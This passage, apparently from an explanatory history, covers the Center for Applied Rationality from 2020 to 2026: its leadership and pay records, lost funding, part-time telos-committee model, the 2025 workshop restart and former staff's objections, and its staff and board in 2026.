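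Logan Strohl, who worked at CFAR for a couple of years and quit at the beginning of 2021, went further in May 2022, in a discussion niplav had started about whether CFAR was defunct. Strohl advised against working at CFAR to learn basic skills in rationality, teaching and running workshops before trying anything more ambitious, because "CFAR is unusually likely to be bad for you", and hoped people would learn those skills somewhere else. Strohl gave no details, and other former staff remembered the place more kindly. Salamon had once hoped that a year or two at CFAR would do people lasting good, but by 2019 she too thought that it risked harming them.

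## Who has run CFAR since 2020?

Salamon has run CFAR since Telleen-Lawton stopped being executive director, most likely in 2021. Neither of them seems to have announced his departure, and CFAR did not appoint a separate successor. At the end of 2025, a reader of *What’s going on at CFAR?* asked who was leading CFAR, and Salamon replied, "I'm executive director; the buck stops with me." For most of the years in between, she had little to manage because CFAR had almost stopped running workshops.

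### Why the workshops stopped

CFAR was losing a major funder before the pandemic closed its workshops. Open Philanthropy awarded it a final $375,000 for general support, an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations. Open Philanthropy gave no public reason for leaving, but the closure can't have been the reason, because Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of its money, dates the award to February 2020. Open Philanthropy had valued the workshops mainly because it believed they drew promising people into effective altruism and towards more useful careers. It kept some confidence in CFAR, since its list of grants includes $700,000 in 2022 for SPARC, a summer programme for teenagers.

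During their sabbatical in 2020, the staff considered online workshops, mentoring over Zoom or helping other organisations. CFAR then lost its recruiting work as well, because MIRI discontinued the research programmes it had been hiring for. MIRI had covered the direct costs of AIRCS and lent researchers to help run it because it needed staff for those programmes. In October 2021 Salamon wrote that the end of the programmes, more than COVID, was why AIRCS hadn't resumed once people had vaccines.

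These losses explain why the workshops stopped, but Salamon's own doubts probably account for much of the five-year gap that followed. When CFAR announced its return in September 2025, she wrote that she had had "something of an existential crisis in 2020". She had come to worry that CFAR, and her recruiting for MIRI, relied too much on getting many people to line up behind the same story.

That December, in *What's going on at CFAR?*, she added that the old workshops had too often tried to do something "to" the guests. She said she had been constantly frightened about AI, and had paid most attention to guests who might work on AI safety, give money or spread CFAR's culture. She hesitated to run workshops again mainly because she didn't know whether she could change this, she said. CFAR (2025) describes the break on its website by saying that it "declared narrative bankruptcy".

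### When Telleen-Lawton left

The best evidence for the date is in CFAR's tax returns, which list its officers and what it paid them. ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer*, a database of charities' returns, has these figures for the three people who managed CFAR in this period:

| Year | Telleen-Lawton, executive director | Salamon, president | Jack Carroll, director of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
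| 2018 | $65,771 | $57,000 | Not listed |
| 2019 | $75,000 | $57,000 | Not listed |
| 2020 | $51,379 | $53,932 | $71,152 |
| 2021 | $21,194 | $30,556 | $71,612 |
| 2022 | Not listed | $55,855 | $148,275 |
| 2023 | Not listed | $23,482 | $111,607 |

Telleen-Lawton's 2021 pay equalled about five months' pay at his 2020 rate. He may have left that spring, or stayed longer and worked fewer hours, since CFAR was moving its staff from salaries to hourly pay. In its return for 2021, submitted in August 2022, CFAR (2022) named Salamon as principal officer instead of Telleen-Lawton, whom it had named the year before.

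Telleen-Lawton probably left in 2021. His pay dropped, he is missing from the 2022 list, and Salamon did not include him when she named CFAR's core staff in May 2022. The list alone would not be enough to show that he had left, since the 2017 list omits Michaud, who was executive director all that year. Telleen-Lawton doesn't seem to have given a public reason for leaving. Carroll earned more than Salamon every year from 2020 to 2023, which suggests that Carroll was doing much of the daily work, although pay is a poor guide to who made the decisions.

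The totals in the same returns are misleading because they include Lightcone Infrastructure, the group that runs LessWrong, which was then legally a project of CFAR. Lightcone is the reason CFAR's income rose from $2.3 million in 2020 to $11.6 million in 2022, while CFAR was running hardly any workshops. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 divides its programme spending into $8,968,694, evidently for Lightcone, and $957,491, about a tenth of the total, for workshops and related research. Workshops brought in only $27,480. CFAR also bought the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, that year for use as a research centre, and its total assets rose from $4.4 million to $26.1 million. The highly paid "team leads" listed in the returns for 2022 and 2023, including Pace and Habryka, worked on Lightcone and had not taken over management of the workshops.

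### Hourly staff and the telos committee

In May 2022, in reply to a question about whether CFAR was defunct, Salamon wrote that she was at a small experimental workshop with nine other people. Two of them, Carroll and a colleague who goes by Vaniver, were core staff, and most of the rest were adjunct instructors. Salamon and Keys were the other two core staff. All four worked part-time for hourly pay, so that nobody would feel obliged to fill a week with tasks that only looked like CFAR's work.

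CFAR had also changed how it chose its projects. In about late 2020, Elizabeth Garrett set up a scheme that let core staff and trained instructors propose their own projects and use CFAR's money or venue. A "telos committee" (*telos* is Greek for a purpose or end) released the money. It checked that the applicant really wanted to do the project, then tried not to interfere. Applicants didn't have to persuade the others that the project was good. CFAR stopped doing anything that nobody really wanted to do, including the mainline workshops. Salamon liked the results so far, though she called them "pretty low-key". She thought CFAR might have needed to wind down before it could build anything new.

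A reader objected that many extremely valuable projects are boring, and that the people doing them often feel burnt out. If CFAR dropped whatever didn't feel like saving the world, it would probably not end up with the most effective projects. The mainline workshops partly support this. Salamon thought they had done many people real good, but she didn't have "quite the fire" to organise one, so CFAR didn't hold any.

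Workshops could still happen under this arrangement when someone was keen to run one. In the same discussion, Salamon mentioned an adjunct instructor who kept saying she might run one in Prague, and that autumn CFAR held four in the Czech Republic. The workshops were free, partly because they were new and experimental. By the end of 2025, only a few old telos projects remained, and CFAR was not taking new applications because it couldn't afford them.

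### The 2025 restart

CFAR tested its new approach in a mini-workshop at Arbor Summer Camp that ran from a Monday afternoon to a Thursday morning. It promised a roughly even mix of old and experimental classes, and wanted participants to feel more like fellow investigators. In September it announced two full-length pilots, one in California in November and one near Austin, Texas, the following January. Fees ranged from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, while the old workshops had cost $3,900. CFAR also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, to show that it no longer wanted to be the only one. Several readers found the new name ungrammatical or embarrassing to say aloud, and Salamon soon softened the request.

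The biggest change was that every instructor and curriculum developer now works very part-time, whereas full-time employees did most of the teaching before 2020. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon gave two main reasons. She thought part-time work was healthier after the strain of the earlier years. It also meant that few of the staff depended on CFAR for their income or sense of purpose, so they could more easily discuss whether it should change course or close. She added that donations went further because people kept thinking about the classes even when they worked only a few hours a week. Yudkowsky had told her that this kind of work needs to be mixed with other things, but she hadn't believed him.

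Early reports were good, but they come from the people running the workshops. In November, participants rated a long exercise called Questing above every other activity. They took turns of about ten minutes as a "hero", who worked on anything they liked, and a "sidekick", who helped at the hero's direction. Salamon recalled that similar exercises had once left many people feeling hurried or attacked. She also reported that Carroll had liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling at war with them. When a reader found this sad, Carroll replied that "at war" was an exaggeration. Carroll had always liked the participants in many ways, but until November had felt pressure to represent CFAR and its skills, and had hidden outside class as much as possible.

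Salamon also published the principles she meant to follow. One is not to place a large burden on anyone unless the people involved understand its purpose and can see the results. Another is to be able to shut down within a few months without leaving anyone stranded. She plans to review the principles every three months, and to announce if she changes her mind about one or if CFAR gets a leader who may not share them. She described these as plans, not permanent promises.

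She was more definite about her own role. She used to be uneasy about leading because she thought it meant asking colleagues to act against their own judgement. She now wants everyone at CFAR to do only what makes sense both to them and to her. That gives her a veto, though she said she was happy for instructors to test ideas she wouldn't have chosen herself.

### Sabien's objection

Sabien responded to CFAR's September announcement by saying he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending the workshops. He had had no contact with CFAR since he left and couldn't predict what the workshops would be like, but he distrusted the "motives, methods, and competence" of some of the team. He argued that participants at a retreat are vulnerable because they spend days questioning their own habits and values among strangers, under instructors of higher status, and he did not expect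 CFAR to take proper care of them. In June 2022, after hearing of plans for something similar, he had emailed one of the people who worried him to say they should leave it to others, but he got no answer.

Asked whether the old workshops had been any better, Sabien said they hadn't been careful enough either. He had seen some staff put their own, often undisclosed, agendas ahead of participants' interests. He thought more than 95 per cent of participants had been unaffected, but 5 per cent of the roughly 1,800 people who have attended CFAR's longer events would be 90 people. He expected no improvement without people such as Amodei, Galef, Keys and himself. He put little weight on assurances that the staff had changed, writing that he had believed such assurances from Salamon before and had suffered for it.

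Salamon said this did not describe her or anyone else on the team. "I did and do feel a duty of care," she wrote, and said that when she had hoped to recruit a participant for AI safety, she had generally told them so. The mistakes she had been trying to correct concerned how CFAR shaped the beliefs of a whole community, and she did not think it had failed in its basic duties to individuals. She admitted harming some people, mostly not participants in mainline workshops, by pressing on parts of their thinking that couldn't take the pressure. She expected the new workshops to do subtle damage to some people too, and hoped to make that rarer.

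One of Salamon's former colleagues on AIRCS supported her, but described a situation that makes Sabien's worry easy to understand. Staff had deep personal conversations with participants for several days, then met to decide, fairly quickly, who was good enough for MIRI, which could feel callous. But CFAR had said openly that AIRCS was for recruitment, and the colleague knew of no case of staff exploiting or mistreating anyone.

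Another reader asked Sabien for details, saying that nobody can answer an unspecified charge and that it might count against CFAR for years. He replied that he was being as specific as he could. He also noted that his comment had a score of minus two after 18 votes, which he took to mean that nearly half the voters agreed with him. If CFAR harmed only a few people, he argued, most attendees would naturally disagree. That is true, but the vote would look much the same if he were wrong, so it is weak evidence either way. His years at CFAR are a better reason to take the warning seriously, but without details an outsider can't judge how far it applies to the present team.

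The same discussion included a separate complaint that rationality workshops seemed to trigger psychosis. Salamon answered that she knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after CFAR's longer events, and one in a person who was due to attend but hadn't yet. She didn't say how many people were waiting to attend, so their rate can't be compared with the rate among attendees. The announcement advised anyone with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first.

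Salamon had also heard quieter doubts from old friends and colleagues, but said a sizable majority of the people she heard from were enthusiastic. Like Scholl, the former instructor Lauren Lee, who also goes by Renshin, had publicly welcomed the restart. Leah Libresco, who had taught at CFAR for a year, was glad to see it experimenting again.

### The proposal to bring Valentine back

In the December post, Salamon announced that CFAR was considering Valentine for its workshop staff, which would reverse its 2018 public statement. She made the announcement in a fundraising appeal so that anyone who objected could decline to give. Readers had trouble finding the original decision because CFAR had not named Valentine in it.

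Salamon had worked closely with Valentine for two years at LARC/Bramble, a CFAR spin-off that runs more specialised retreats, and had found it "comfortable, wholesome, and generative". She also wanted another person around who had seen CFAR's early successes and failures. But she thought his natural style was a bit more charismatic than CFAR now wants from its instructors, who are meant to offer exercises without dazzling anyone. CFAR doesn't seem to have announced a decision, and in October 2026 its staff page still listed him only among the alumni.

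### Money, staff and board in 2026

CFAR had about $129,000 at the end of December 2025, enough for roughly four months. It set a basic fundraising target of $125,000 and a higher one of $200,000. For 2026 it expected to spend $72,000 on administration and $25,000 on developing classes, and to lose about $130,600 on four workshops and $20,000 to $50,000 on the Bodega Bay house. Selling the house would have paid for a few more years of operation. Salamon said that if the new approach couldn't support itself, she would close CFAR rather than go back to the old one.

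CFAR doesn't seem to have published the fundraiser's final total. The Austin workshop went ahead, and on 16 June 2026 Davis Kingsley and Preston Greene's *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* announced another in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October. By then the four months were long over, so CFAR must have found more money. It had probably also saved some by holding fewer workshops than planned, since the November workshop had lost about $28,400.

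In October 2026 CFAR listed seven staff. Salamon was president, the other six were all curriculum developers and instructors, and nobody had the title of executive director.

| Staff member | Background |
|---|---|
| Anna Salamon | Cofounder; worked at MIRI from 2008 |
| Jack Carroll | On the staff by 2018; later director of operations |
| Davis Kingsley | Has worked with CFAR in various roles since 2014 |
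| Preston Greene | Former tenured philosophy professor in Singapore |
| Stephanie Payor | Software engineer and designer, formerly at Google |
| Divia Eden | Computer science graduate; also on CFAR's board |
| John Salvatier | Software engineer; main author of PyMC3, a statistics package |

Only Salamon and Carroll remain from the core staff of May 2022. The board has changed too. Michael Blume and Jesse Liptrap had been its secretary and treasurer since at least 2013, and the EA Forum entry on CFAR still listed them on the board with Salamon in mid-2022. CFAR's tax return for that year lists Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Eden in their place. The change probably came in the second half of 2022, unless the EA Forum entry was already out of date.

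The same three directors were in place in October 2026, with Salamon as chair. The other two could outvote her, but Eden also works for her, so Mowshowitz is the only director who isn't on the staff.
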